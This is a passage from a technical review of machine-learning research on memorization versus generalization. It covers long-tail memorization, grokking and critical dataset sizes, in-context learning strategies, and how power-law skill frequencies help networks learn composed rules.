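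The argument also applies when some labels are wrong. If an example is the only one of its kind, its label is the learner's best evidence, so the learner should store that label as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. If the learner has seen many other examples of that kind, it can work out the correct label from them, and storing a wrong label may do harm.

### Removing memorized images

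Feldman's theory predicts that networks will do worse without the examples they memorize. Some indirect evidence for this already existed from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect a network, and so limits memorization. In results that Feldman cites, private training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. But it also adds noise, which might account for some of the loss.

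Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the prediction directly in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the networks trained on a given image with those that weren't. Removing one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. Memorized images were therefore slightly more useful than average.

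The researchers also looked for pairs of images in which memorizing a training image made the network more accurate on a particular test image. In CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. Of those 888 images, 774 depended strongly on only one training image. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained with and without the training images from these pairs.

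| Test images | Trained on all images | Trained without the images in the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

Feldman and Zhang chose the 888 images for their dependence on the missing training images, so a large drop on them was expected. It is more informative that these images account for nearly all of the overall loss (2.38 of 2.54 points). As expected of exemplars, the stored images seem to have helped with a few lookalikes and almost nothing else.

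Some of the pairs are artefacts of how the data were collected. The strongest influences, those above 0.4, nearly always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of these came from pairs that showed similar things but weren't from the same set of photographs.

Later work found the same pattern in text. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports that removing the most memorized examples hurt performance on three language tasks much more than removing random ones. The survey *SoK* (2023) notes that useful and useless examples both have high memorization scores and can be told apart only by their effect on other cases. The benefit also depends on the data containing many small groups of similar examples. According to *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023), some theoretical studies instead assume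 that each class is a single noisy population, in which case a learner can do as well as possible without memorizing rare noisy examples.

### How many repetitions storage takes

Even if storing a rare case would help, a network may not manage it after one or two presentations. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) measured how many presentations a network needs. The researchers trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, with Zipfian frequencies (α = 1). The sequences followed no rule, so a network could predict their bits only by storing them. The researchers counted a sequence as memorized once the network predicted 90% of its bits correctly.

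The networks stored about 0.5 to 1 bit per weight, so a network with 10 million weights could hold roughly 50,000 to 100,000 sequences. They stored the common sequences first, so a network too small for the whole set missed the rare ones.

Rare sequences needed fewer presentations to be learned than common ones. In 12-layer networks, the number needed was proportional to rank to the power −0.7, up to a rank that was higher for larger networks. A sequence 100 times rarer than another therefore needed about 25 times fewer presentations, but still took about four times as long to learn because it appeared less often.

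This was probably because the networks reached rare sequences later in training, when they had become better at storing sequences in general, rather than because the sequences were rare. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new ones partway through training, the networks learned the new set faster than they had learned the old one. The largest of the one-layer networks memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation. The improvement seems to come partly from the attention layers, which learned to pass on information that identifies any given sequence. However, the one-layer networks forgot the old sequences once those stopped appearing.

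Facts in ordinary text are harder to store. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and other things mentioned in each passage of Wikipedia, then trained language models with up to 1 billion weights on the passages. They could then count how often a question's subject appeared in the same passage as its answer, and test every 20,000 training steps whether the largest model knew the fact.

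The model both learned and forgot common facts more often than rare ones. It learned 8% of the facts that appeared 1 to 10 times between tests and forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times. Some of the extra forgetting is expected, because a model can forget only what it has learned, and it had learned more of the common facts.

Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but hardly any better on rarer ones. With the random sequences, by contrast, larger networks stored more of the tail. Each appearance of a fact probably does less to fix it in memory than a repeat of a random sequence does, because a fact rarely appears twice in the same words and a language model has to learn much else from the same text. These models missed many of the rare facts that Feldman's argument suggests they should store.

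### When a rule covers the tail

Feldman's argument applies only where the learner cannot work out rare cases from common ones. A learner that can add, for example, does not need to have seen a rare sum to get it right. The theorem still holds, because its penalty is for errors on examples, and a learner with the right rule avoids those errors without storing the examples.

Most languages fall between sums, which follow rules, and capital cities, which have to be memorized. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) studied formal grammars, which generate strings by applying rules with fixed probabilities. The study tracked three strings of different frequencies as the language model Mistral-7B trained on them repeatedly. Measured by how well it predicted each string, the model memorized the most common one after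 6 passes through the data and the other two after 10 and 12.

The order reversed under a stricter measure, which counts a string as memorized only when the model predicts it better than it ever could by training on the other strings alone. A common string shares more of its rules with other strings, so the model can predict it fairly well without having seen it. Much of what looks like storage of common strings may therefore be knowledge of the grammar. Larger training sets reduced memorization by this measure, although they made the model better at reproducing its training strings.

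For the grammars that Ghosh and colleagues studied, at least some of the memorization did not help the model to generalize. When the researchers temporarily left out strings that the model had already learned, it memorized less and predicted new strings about as well or better. They conclude that some memorization is unavoidable, because the models had always memorized some strings by the time they predicted new ones best, but this shows only that the two happened together.

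### Rules with stored exceptions

English speakers need both the *-ed* rule and the form *went*. Some psychological models, such as RULEX, explain category learning as a rule with remembered exceptions. A neural network can also learn a rule and memorize exceptions to it. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on half of the possible sums in modular addition, with 35% of the training answers replaced by random ones. With nothing in training to discourage memorization, a network got nearly all the unseen sums right and also reproduced the altered answers.

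The rule and the exceptions were in largely separate parts of the network. Some neurons had weights that rose and fell in regular waves, a pattern known to perform modular addition, and the others had irregular weights. Removing the most irregular neurons first made the network lose the altered answers but not the ability to add, and removing the most regular ones first had the opposite effect.

Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training, could remove the exceptions altogether. The network then gave the correct sum even for training examples with altered answers. This is useful if the exceptions are mistakes, but the same penalty might remove true exceptions like *went*.

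Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, explain mathematically how one learner can do both. In their model, most training labels follow a simple rule and the rest are random "facts". The learner, which isn't told which are which, has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the facts. A linear classifier cannot do both well. A learner that compares each input with all the stored examples can, if its measure of similarity has a suitable form, such as

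$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

Here $\rho$ is 1 for two identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$ set the strength of each part. If inputs have 10,000 random features, $\rho$ is typically about 0.01 for two different inputs, so $\rho^2$ is about 0.0001. The squared part therefore has almost no effect unless the same input appears again, so the learner can use it to store a fact without disturbing other answers. The linear parts are also small, but over many examples they add up to an approximation of the rule. So a learner that only compares examples can behave much as if it had a rule and a list of exceptions.

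The amount of regularization (penalties such as weight decay) that works best for new inputs can still make the learner worse at recalling facts. In an image task, deeper networks that learned their own features largely avoided this trade-off. Unlike in Feldman's theory, storing a fact in this model never helps with a new case, because the facts are isolated.

Stored cases can also supply the parts that a rule combines. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) analysed a linear model that adds up the contributions of the features in each example. Suppose the model has learned that two common features contribute 3 and 4, and one training example combines them with a rare feature for a total of 12. The rare feature must contribute 5, and the model can use that value in combinations that were not in its training data. This works if most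 examples contain no more than one rare feature, because a single total doesn't determine two unknown values.

The researchers found a similar effect in neural networks trained to add the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but some were characters from other alphabets, each of which appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results could handle two of these rare characters together if they had memorized the training data. They did much worse when strong weight decay kept them from memorizing. Networks that received all three images as a single input also did much worse, which suggests that storing the rare characters helps only if the network can also treat them as separate parts.

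## How the number of distinct cases decides between storing and generalizing

Each example a network stores takes up more of its capacity, whereas a rule takes up the same amount however many cases it covers. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 sums, each with one of 113 possible answers. Storing one answer takes about 6.8 bits, so storing 100 takes about 680 bits and storing 10,000 takes about 68,000. If the rule took 10,000 bits (an invented figure), storing the answers would take fewer bits for up to about 1,470 sums, and the rule would take fewer beyond that, even if every sum were equally frequent.

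A network doesn't always end up with the more efficient solution, though. The outcome also depends on whether training penalizes inefficiency, how fast the network learns each solution and which one fits the training data better.

### Grokking and the critical dataset size

In **grokking**, a network fits all its training examples while failing on new ones, then starts getting the new ones right after much more training. Power and colleagues reported this in 2021. Varma, Shah and colleagues explained it as a competition between a circuit that memorizes the training examples and one that generalizes (*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, 2023).

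The network gives every possible answer a score. Once it gets all the training examples right, it can still lower its loss by making the right answers' scores even higher, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the weights back down. The network therefore minimizes

$$L(w) = L_{\text{fit}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w\|^2$$

where $L_{\text{fit}}$ measures how well it fits the data and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. If the generalizing circuit is the more efficient one, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the other. Generalization comes late because the network learns the memorizing circuit faster. In a toy simulation, the network never generalized if the generalizing circuit was less efficient, and it generalized without a delay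 if it learned both circuits equally fast.

Adding training examples should affect only the memorizing circuit, which has to change for nearly every new example, while the generalizing circuit already gives the right answer. Varma and colleagues tested this on small transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They isolated memorization by training networks on random answers. To isolate generalization, they used large training sets and kept networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric method. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but the generalizing networks did not. There should therefore be a **critical dataset size** at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

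This led to predictions of two behaviours that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported. One was **ungrokking**, in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums, then on a small subset of them. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other sums fell sharply to almost zero. This threshold was nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks train on new material, because the subset contained only sums the networks had already trained on.

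The other prediction was **semi-grokking**, in which the two circuits are so evenly matched that the network generalizes only partly. The theory allowed for this but did not require it. In 200 training runs with 1,500 to 2,050 sums, slightly above the estimated critical size, at least six clearly ended this way, one of them with 83% accuracy on new sums. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these networks would have generalized fully with more training.

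The successful predictions are good evidence for the theory, but it is incomplete. Grokking also happens without weight decay, though more slowly, and Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits. The critical size also can't depend only on the number of distinct sums. These training sets were random samples, so adding sums also improved coverage. When Hu and colleagues left a square block of sums out of training, their networks failed on it despite having seen most of the other sums.

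### More cases can speed up learning or slow it down

Above the critical size, additional examples can make a network generalize much sooner. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained simple networks on modular addition and division with 384 combinations of settings. Doubling the share of possible examples used for training cut the time to generalize by a factor of about four, while doubling the network's width cut it by a factor of only 1.2.

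Kataria's results also seem to conflict with the theory that weight decay doesn't affect the critical size. Fewer than 60% of networks generalized with the weakest weight decay, while nearly all did when it was at least ten times stronger. Kataria conjectures that memorization is stable when weight decay is weak. However, training stopped after 150,000 steps, and by Kataria's formula, generalization takes about 4.4 times as long when weight decay is a tenth as strong. Some of the networks that didn't generalize might have done so with more training.

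More training examples can slow generalization. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) trained small transformers to compare two five-letter strings and fill in a table of 36 alignment scores by a fixed rule. The networks generalized fastest with a medium-sized training set and more slowly with larger ones. This slowdown did not occur with three-digit multiplication.

One possible reason is that small samples contain accidental patterns that help a network start learning a rule. So and colleagues studied this with Rule 90, which turns a cell on when exactly one of its two neighbours is on. Neither neighbour alone predicts the answer across all possible inputs, but in a small sample one of them usually does slightly, and this correlation weakens as the sample grows. When the researchers deliberately added such biases to the training data, networks learned the rule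 faster and could apply it to unbiased data.

Larger training sets also made memorization slower. So and colleagues attached four random bits to each table of scores, and the network could learn these bits only by storing them. It took longer to learn them as the training set grew, and with large sets it learned the much longer table before the bits. This supports the idea that storing examples gets harder as the number of cases rises, even where the rule itself takes longer to learn.

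### When each case is a task

A network can also store whole tasks. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression tasks. Each input contained example points from one task, and the network had to predict the value of the next point. This is in-context learning, because the network uses examples in its input without changing its weights. When **task diversity**, the number of distinct tasks in training, was low, the network learned only those tasks. Above a threshold, it could also solve new ones.

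*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reproduced this effect in three settings. The simplest uses urns of coloured balls. The network sees balls drawn from one urn, with replacement, and predicts the next colour. It can store the urns from training and work out which one the balls probably came from, or it can use the colour proportions of the balls it has just seen, after adding one to each colour's count.

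Suppose training had only two urns, one with 80% red balls and one with 30%. After three red balls and one blue, the first method gives a 72% chance of red for the next ball and the second gives 67%. The first is better on average for these two urns because it uses the proportions learned in training. But if a new urn is half red, then after 50 red balls and 50 blue ones the first method settles on the 30% urn and gives about a 30% chance of red, while the second correctly gives 50%.

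Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network as a Bayesian learner that weighs how well each method fits the training data against how complex it is. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the stored urns is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-a}\,(L_G - L_M) \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $L_G$ and $L_M$ are the average losses of the general method and the stored urns on the training data, and $K_G$ and $K_M$ are their complexities. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing each method's code and data, and they fitted $a$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the network's behaviour. The network's prediction is a weighted average of the two methods' predictions, with a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the stored urns.

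The first term grows with training, because the stored urns fit the training data better and the evidence for them builds up. The second term is a penalty that grows with the number of urns. The table assumes $\gamma = 1$ and $a = 0.5$ and uses invented values to show how the two terms interact. With the smaller set of urns, the difference in loss is 0.1 and the penalty is 20. Doubling the number of urns doubles the penalty to 40 and reduces the difference in loss to 0.08, since a longer list of urns gives predictions closer to those of the general method.

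| Training steps | η, smaller set | Weight on stored urns | η, twice as many urns | Weight on stored urns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 0.00005 | 8 − 40 = −32 | about 0 |
| 32,400 | 18 − 20 = −2 | 0.12 | 14.4 − 40 = −25.6 | about 0 |
| 40,000 | 20 − 20 = 0 | 0.50 | 16 − 40 = −24 | about 0 |
| 48,400 | 22 − 20 = 2 | 0.88 | 17.6 − 40 = −22.4 | about 0 |
| 250,000 | 50 − 20 = 30 | about 1 | 40 − 40 = 0 | 0.50 |

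With twice as many urns, the network takes more than six times as long to reach equal weight between the two methods. If a researcher stopped training after 100,000 steps, the smaller set would appear to be below a diversity threshold and the larger set above it. The threshold therefore depends on how long training lasts. Raventós and colleagues had claimed that with many tasks, further training only brings a network closer to the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such a network could still drift slowly towards the stored tasks.

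The formula fits very well for one with only three adjustable numbers. Across 72 sets of conditions, its predictions explained an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' outputs for regression. They had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the outputs for urns and an average agreement of 0.92 for a classification task. But the fit was measured only on sequences from training tasks, and it doesn't show that the network contains both methods and averages them. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that the compressed size of a method may be a poor guide to how complex the method is for a transformer.

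### Why generalization can be temporary

In the urn task, the network generalizes first and later relies on stored urns, which is the reverse of grokking. The order differs because of how well the two solutions fit the training data. In modular addition, the rule and the stored sums both give every training answer correctly, so training can favor the more efficient one. In the urn task, the stored urns always predict the training data at least slightly better than the general method. The network may use the simpler general method early on, but with few urns and long training it eventually switches to the stored solution.

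Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside networks as this happened. Their transformers learned from sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The researchers compared the networks with four ideal predictors:

| | Uses how often each symbol appears | Uses which symbol follows which |
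|---|---|---|
| Works from the current sequence alone | 1-Gen | 2-Gen |
| Identifies a stored chain | 1-Mem | 2-Mem |

All the networks began close to 1-Gen. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains moved to 1-Mem and then to 2-Mem, and never learned to predict new chains well. Those trained on more switched abruptly to 2-Gen, the best method for new chains. 2-Gen is a general method, although it works by looking up examples. The network finds earlier appearances of the current symbol in the sequence and checks what came next.

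Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold of 94 chains to a race between circuits. Slowing the learning of the 2-Gen circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization by giving the network the identity of each chain raised the threshold about tenfold. At 94 chains, some networks soon learned 2-Gen, while others trained on the same chains had not learned it after 50,000 steps, so chance differences between runs decided the outcome.

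Networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains still moved from 2-Gen to 2-Mem. The move took longer as the number of chains grew, and by extrapolation it would never happen at about 7,000 chains. A second estimate, based on the share of chains that networks memorized, put the limit at about 5,000. Gibson and colleagues think that a network can't store and retrieve more chains than this limit. But no experiment can show that a network will never memorize, and the two estimates differ enough that the limit is only approximate.

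The circuits were quite different. A network using 2-Mem condensed the sequence into a summary that identified the chain. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from another chain, the network made predictions for the other chain. This result is much stronger evidence of storage than matching outputs would be.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives the order of events mathematically for the urn task, which it describes as documents on different topics, where each topic has its own word probabilities. The amount of data a network needs to learn the general counting method depends on the vocabulary and document length, but not on the number of topics. To learn the topics themselves, the network needs more words of training text than there are probabilities to estimate, roughly the number of topics times the vocabulary size.

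With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, that is about 16,400 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. Doubling the number of topics doubles this amount but doesn't change how much data the counting method needs. With more topics, the period in which the network generalizes to new ones is therefore longer. Small transformers followed these predictions closely, with no constants fitted to their results. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that this period must end as the data grow, unless something limits the size of the network or the length of training. The limit of about 7,000 chains would be a case where network size is limited.

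They also object to calling the later solution "memorizing", because the network has stored the topics rather than the documents and can predict new documents on old topics very well. In this sense, a stored topic is more like a learned category than an exemplar. The network does lose its ability to handle new topics.

### How many cases are enough

The number of cases a network needs also depends on how it learns. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained simple networks to judge whether two symbols, each a list of $d$ random numbers, were the same. They used only a few symbols in training and then tested the networks on new ones.

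Some of the networks learned in what researchers call the rich regime, in which training substantially changes how a network represents its inputs. Others learned in the lazy regime, in which the representations hardly change. A lazy network behaves much like an exemplar learner with a fixed measure of similarity. For a rich network with $L \geq 3$ training symbols, Tong and Pehlevan's estimate of the accuracy on new symbols works out at about

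$$\frac{1 + \Phi(z)}{2}, \qquad z = \sqrt{\frac{L(L-1)}{7.42}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 91% for three symbols and 97.5% for five, whatever the value of $d$. For a lazy network, the number of symbols needed may grow as fast as $d^2$, which could mean thousands when $d = 64$. Simulations agreed with both results. Rich networks also needed fewer examples to compare patterns and shapes in images, but the richest one did worst on photographs, possibly because it overfitted them.

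In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) separated the number of rules from the number of cases that illustrate them. They trained a language model with 0.5 billion weights on records of actions in simulated worlds. The model had to learn when each action was possible and what effect it would have.

With the number of training steps fixed, increasing the number of distinct source examples from 50 to 1,600 raised the model's accuracy at choosing possible actions in new situations from 39.0% to 61.8%. Its accuracy at predicting the result of an action rose from 20.8% to 46.3%. Each example was repeated less often in the larger set, so variety helped more than repetition. But increasing the number of action types from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy on the same test questions, which involved only five actions that all the models had learned. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 65.1% at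 choosing actions and from 98.7% to 47.7% at predicting results.

More varied data can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether they add more cases of the same rules or more rules. But these results don't show that the model changed from storing examples to using rules. Accuracy rose gradually, and a learner that compares new situations with stored examples would also improve with more varied data, because new situations would be closer to something it had stored. People also tend to extend a pattern more readily after meeting it with more words, but they too could be using either a rule or stored examples.

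### Do the thresholds carry over to large models?

Larger networks can store more, and experiments partly support the expectation that they need more distinct cases before they generalize. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks were more likely to use stored tasks, as if complexity were penalized less in them. In a simplified version of the 2-Mem circuit, Gibson and colleagues found that the limit on stored chains grew roughly exponentially, up to a point, with the size of the summary that identifies the chain. Removing one layer from the part of the network that reads the summary cut the limit by a factor of ten. A limit near 7,000 chains in a two-layer transformer is therefore very weak evidence about the limit in a large language model.

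A network with room to store its training data won't necessarily do so. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on half of the possible divisions modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, there are 6,328 training examples. At their estimated capacity of 0.785 bits per weight, a network would need about 55,000 weights to memorize them. Yet some networks with more than enough capacity to memorize their training examples generalized without memorizing them first.

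Speed explained this better than capacity did. As networks grew, the time they needed to memorize random answers fell faster than the time they needed to generalize, and they began to memorize first at about the size where the two times crossed. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.99, but the observed sizes were typically about 32% smaller. This gap changed with the task and training settings, so the numbers have to be measured again for each new setting, even among small transformers.

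Large language models also learn many things at once. Varma and colleagues expect such models to contain many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, so there may be no sudden switch like the one in modular addition. A model could have a rule for something it has seen in thousands of forms and rely on stored cases for something it has seen in ten. More distinct cases will probably still favour a rule in larger models, but none of the specific thresholds can be expected to hold. If storage capacity keeps growing as quickly as it did in the simplified circuit, large models would seldom run out of room, and whether they generalize would depend more on which solution they learn faster and how long they train.

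## How unequal frequencies help networks learn composed rules

Gradient descent may never find a rule, even one that fits the data perfectly and takes less space to store than the examples. This often happens when a rule combines several steps and the training data include only the final answer, because a learner that hasn't mastered the steps can't identify which one caused an error. In several experiments with neural networks, skewed data worked better than uniform data, even though skewed data give little practice with the rare steps and the tests used all the steps equally often.

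### Skewed training and uniform tests

In *The Power of Power Law*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on four tasks that combine simple parts called skills. For training, they sampled the skills either uniformly or from a power law, and they always tested on uniform samples. In the main comparisons, they assigned the skills' frequency ranks at random, so the common skills weren't systematically easier.

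In one task, the network had to solve arithmetic problems with four operations, such as 23 + 15 × 7 − 42 × 3, without writing out any working. A skill was an operation with its number, such as "+3". After 10,000 training steps, a network with 0.6 billion weights solved about 82% of uniformly sampled problems if it had trained on power-law data with α = 1, and about 64% if it had trained on uniform data, averaged over four runs.

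The difference was larger for permutations. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and the network had to work out the result of applying four of these reorderings in turn. It learned this almost perfectly with α = 1.5 but failed to learn it under uniform sampling.

Storing whole sequences could not have produced this result. There are about 207 million possible sequences of four permutations, and training used about 51 million samples, so the network had seen at most a quarter of the possible sequences. Copying the answer from a similar sequence wouldn't work well either, because changing any one of the four permutations changes the result. The network also had to handle rare permutations, since at least one of the 24 rarest appears in 59% of the sequences in a uniform test but appeared in only about 3.5% of training sequences. This is good evidence that the network learned to compose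 permutations, at least in sequences of four.

The other two tasks used sentences. In one, the network answered questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Alice?", but with three or four relations instead of two. In the other, it solved template-based school math problems with two to eight operations. The researchers varied the frequencies of the relations in the first task and of the numbers in the second. Networks learned both tasks faster with α = 1 than with uniform sampling.

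### Multiplying hidden signs

To explain these results, Wang and colleagues analysed a much simpler task. Each of $d$ skills has a hidden sign, +1 or −1. Every example lists $k$ skills, and the answer is the product of their signs. The learner has one adjustable weight per skill and multiplies the weights of the skills listed.

Suppose $k = 4$ and the answer is −1. Then an odd number of the four signs must be negative, but the learner can't tell which. If it knew three of them, it could work out the fourth. With 100 skills and α = 1.5, the most common skill makes up 41% of draws. When a rare skill appears, the other three are therefore all the most common one about 7% of the time, and the answer depends only on whether those two skills have the same sign. Under uniform sampling, the chance that the other three are all one particular skill is one in a million.

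The same effect appears in the average gradient step for the weight $w_j$ of skill $j$:

$$\Delta w_j = \eta k\,p_j\left(A^{k-1}s_j - B^{k-1}w_j\right), \qquad A = \sum_i p_i w_i s_i, \qquad B = \sum_i p_i w_i^2$$

Here $s_j$ is the true sign, $p_j$ is the skill's frequency and $\eta$ sets the step size. $A$ measures how well the weights match the true signs, with common skills counting for more. $B$ measures how large the weights are, so if they start small, the term with $B$ has little effect at first. The term $p_j A^{k-1}$ therefore pushes a weight towards its correct sign. The power is $k-1$ because the learner can learn about one skill from an example only to the extent that it has the other $k-1$ right.

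At the start, the weights are random, with a typical size of $r$, and $A$ is typically about $r\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}$. For 100 skills, this is $0.1r$ under uniform sampling and about $0.45r$ with α = 1.5. With $k = 4$, the push on each skill depends on the cube of $A$, which is about 90 times larger in the second case. So although the rarest skill appears about 24 times less often than in uniform data, its initial push is about four times as strong.

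If $A$ starts out negative, the learner ends up with every sign reversed, which doesn't change the answers when $k$ is even.

### From common skills to rare ones

Wang and colleagues divide learning under a power law into three stages. The learner first escapes from a nearly flat region of the loss, then its knowledge of common skills speeds up the learning of rare ones, and finally progress slows because the rarest skills seldom appear. The table illustrates these stages for $d = 100$, $k = 4$, α = 1.5 and $r = 0.1$. It compares the push $p_jA^3$ on the rarest skill under the power law with the push on any skill under uniform sampling, in both cases before the learner has learned that skill.

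| What the learner knows | Push on the rarest skill, α = 1.5 | Push on any skill, uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.00000004 | 0.00000001 |
| The signs of the ten most common skills (any ten under uniform sampling) | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |
| Nearly all the signs | 0.0004 | 0.01 |

The ten most common skills make up about 83% of draws under the power law, so learning them makes the training signal for every other skill about 6,000 times stronger. Under uniform sampling, any ten skills make up only 10% of draws, so learning them helps much less. Uniform sampling is better once the learner knows nearly every skill, because each remaining skill appears more often than it would under the power law.

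The researchers looked for the second stage in the network that learned permutations. Once the network had begun to learn the common permutations, they measured the gradient on sequences that contained one rare permutation. As the theory predicts, the gradient was much larger when the other three permutations were common than when they were of medium frequency.

However, these measurements used permutations ranked in dictionary order, which makes the 24 that leave the first object in place the most common. Any sequence of those also leaves the first object in place, so the common permutations formed an easier task. At α = 1.5 the network learned slightly faster with dictionary order than with a random order, and at α = 1 it learned only with dictionary order. Putting an easier task at the top of the ranking therefore helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because at α = 1.5 the network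 also learned with random and reversed orders.

### What the theorems prove

Wang and colleagues proved that, under uniform sampling, a learner needs either roughly $d^{k/2}$ examples or about that many steps. Two random sets of signs usually agree on about half of the skills, so the correlation between their answers is typically only about $d^{-k/2}$, or 0.0001 for $d = 100$ and $k = 4$. A learner with a poor guess therefore gets almost no indication of whether a small change has improved the guess.

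The proof covers learners that use the data only through averages of limited precision, as gradient descent does. A method that treats the examples as equations and solves them could find the signs from a few hundred uniform examples. It would need more examples if the data were skewed, because every rare skill would have to appear. The advantage of skew in this task comes from how gradient descent learns, since skewed data don't contain more information about the signs.

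For a power law with α > 1, the researchers proved that gradient descent can succeed with about $d^{2\alpha}$ examples if $k$ is even and the weights start small. This is an advantage over uniform sampling only if $k$ is at least 4α, and at exactly 4α the two numbers are about the same. With $d = 100$, and ignoring constants, they compare as follows:

| $k$ | α | Uniform: at least about | Power law: at most about |
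|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The permutation experiment used $k = 4$ and α = 1.5, so even if permutations behaved like signs, the theorems wouldn't prove that skew helps there. But they don't conflict with the result, because the uniform figure is a lower bound and the power-law figure is an upper bound. The arithmetic experiment used α = 1, which the second theorem doesn't cover.

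The learner in the second theorem also multiplies its weights by design, so it only has to find the signs. A transformer has to learn how to combine the skills as well. The support for that part of the learning comes from the experiments.

### How much skew, and what kind

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on permutations with five different exponents, using dictionary order. The table compares their results with what the formula for hidden signs would give for 120 skills and $k = 4$.

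| α | Starting value of $A^3$, relative to uniform | Frequency of the rarest skill, relative to uniform | Did the network learn the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 1/2 | No |
| 0.75 | 5 times | 1/3 | No |
| 1 | 18 times | 1/5 | Yes |
| 1.25 | 53 times | 1/11 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 120 times | 1/27 | Yes, fastest at first but behind by the end |

This fits the theory well. More skew helps the network get started but slows its progress on rare permutations later.

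Another experiment fits less well. The researchers divided the 120 permutations into equal groups, applied the power law to the groups and made all the permutations within a group equally common. Networks learned much more slowly this way, and larger groups slowed them further. With 60 groups of two and α = 1.5, the formula gives a starting value of $A^3$ about 47 times the uniform one. This is higher than the value for the ungrouped power law at α = 1, where the network learned the task. Yet after the same number of training steps, the network with 60 groups had reduced its loss by only about a quarter.

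The strength of the starting signal therefore can't be the only thing that matters. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the network needs small differences in frequency throughout the list, because a symmetric task has many points where the loss is flat but not at its minimum. If they are right, making a few skills common and all the others equally rare would lose much of the benefit.

A network could also learn the permutation task from uniform data if training included easier examples with one, two or three permutations. Its progress still sometimes stalled, but combining the easier examples with power-law sampling largely removed these stalls. So uniform sampling is mainly a problem when nothing else in the training data lets the network learn the parts separately.

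### Biased inputs for parity

Earlier research on parity showed that uneven data can make a hard rule learnable. In one version of the problem, the input is a list of 100 bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of 20 of them, which the learner has to identify. If every bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, no smaller set of bits helps predict the answer, so a learner that has found 19 of the 20 can still do no better than guess.

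Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, made the bits mostly positive. If each bit is positive with probability 39/40, the answer averages about 0.38 when a given relevant bit is positive and −0.38 when it is negative. Irrelevant bits don't change the average. A network can then identify the relevant bits one at a time, which it can't do with uniform data.

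But training on biased data alone did not teach the network the rule. Its training loss reached zero while its error on uniform inputs stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. A typical biased input has two or three negative bits, compared with about 50 in a uniform input, so the network had learned to handle only inputs with few negative bits. When the researchers switched to uniform data, the error quickly fell to zero. Training took 16,000 epochs in total, whereas a network trained only on uniform data had made no progress after 25,000.

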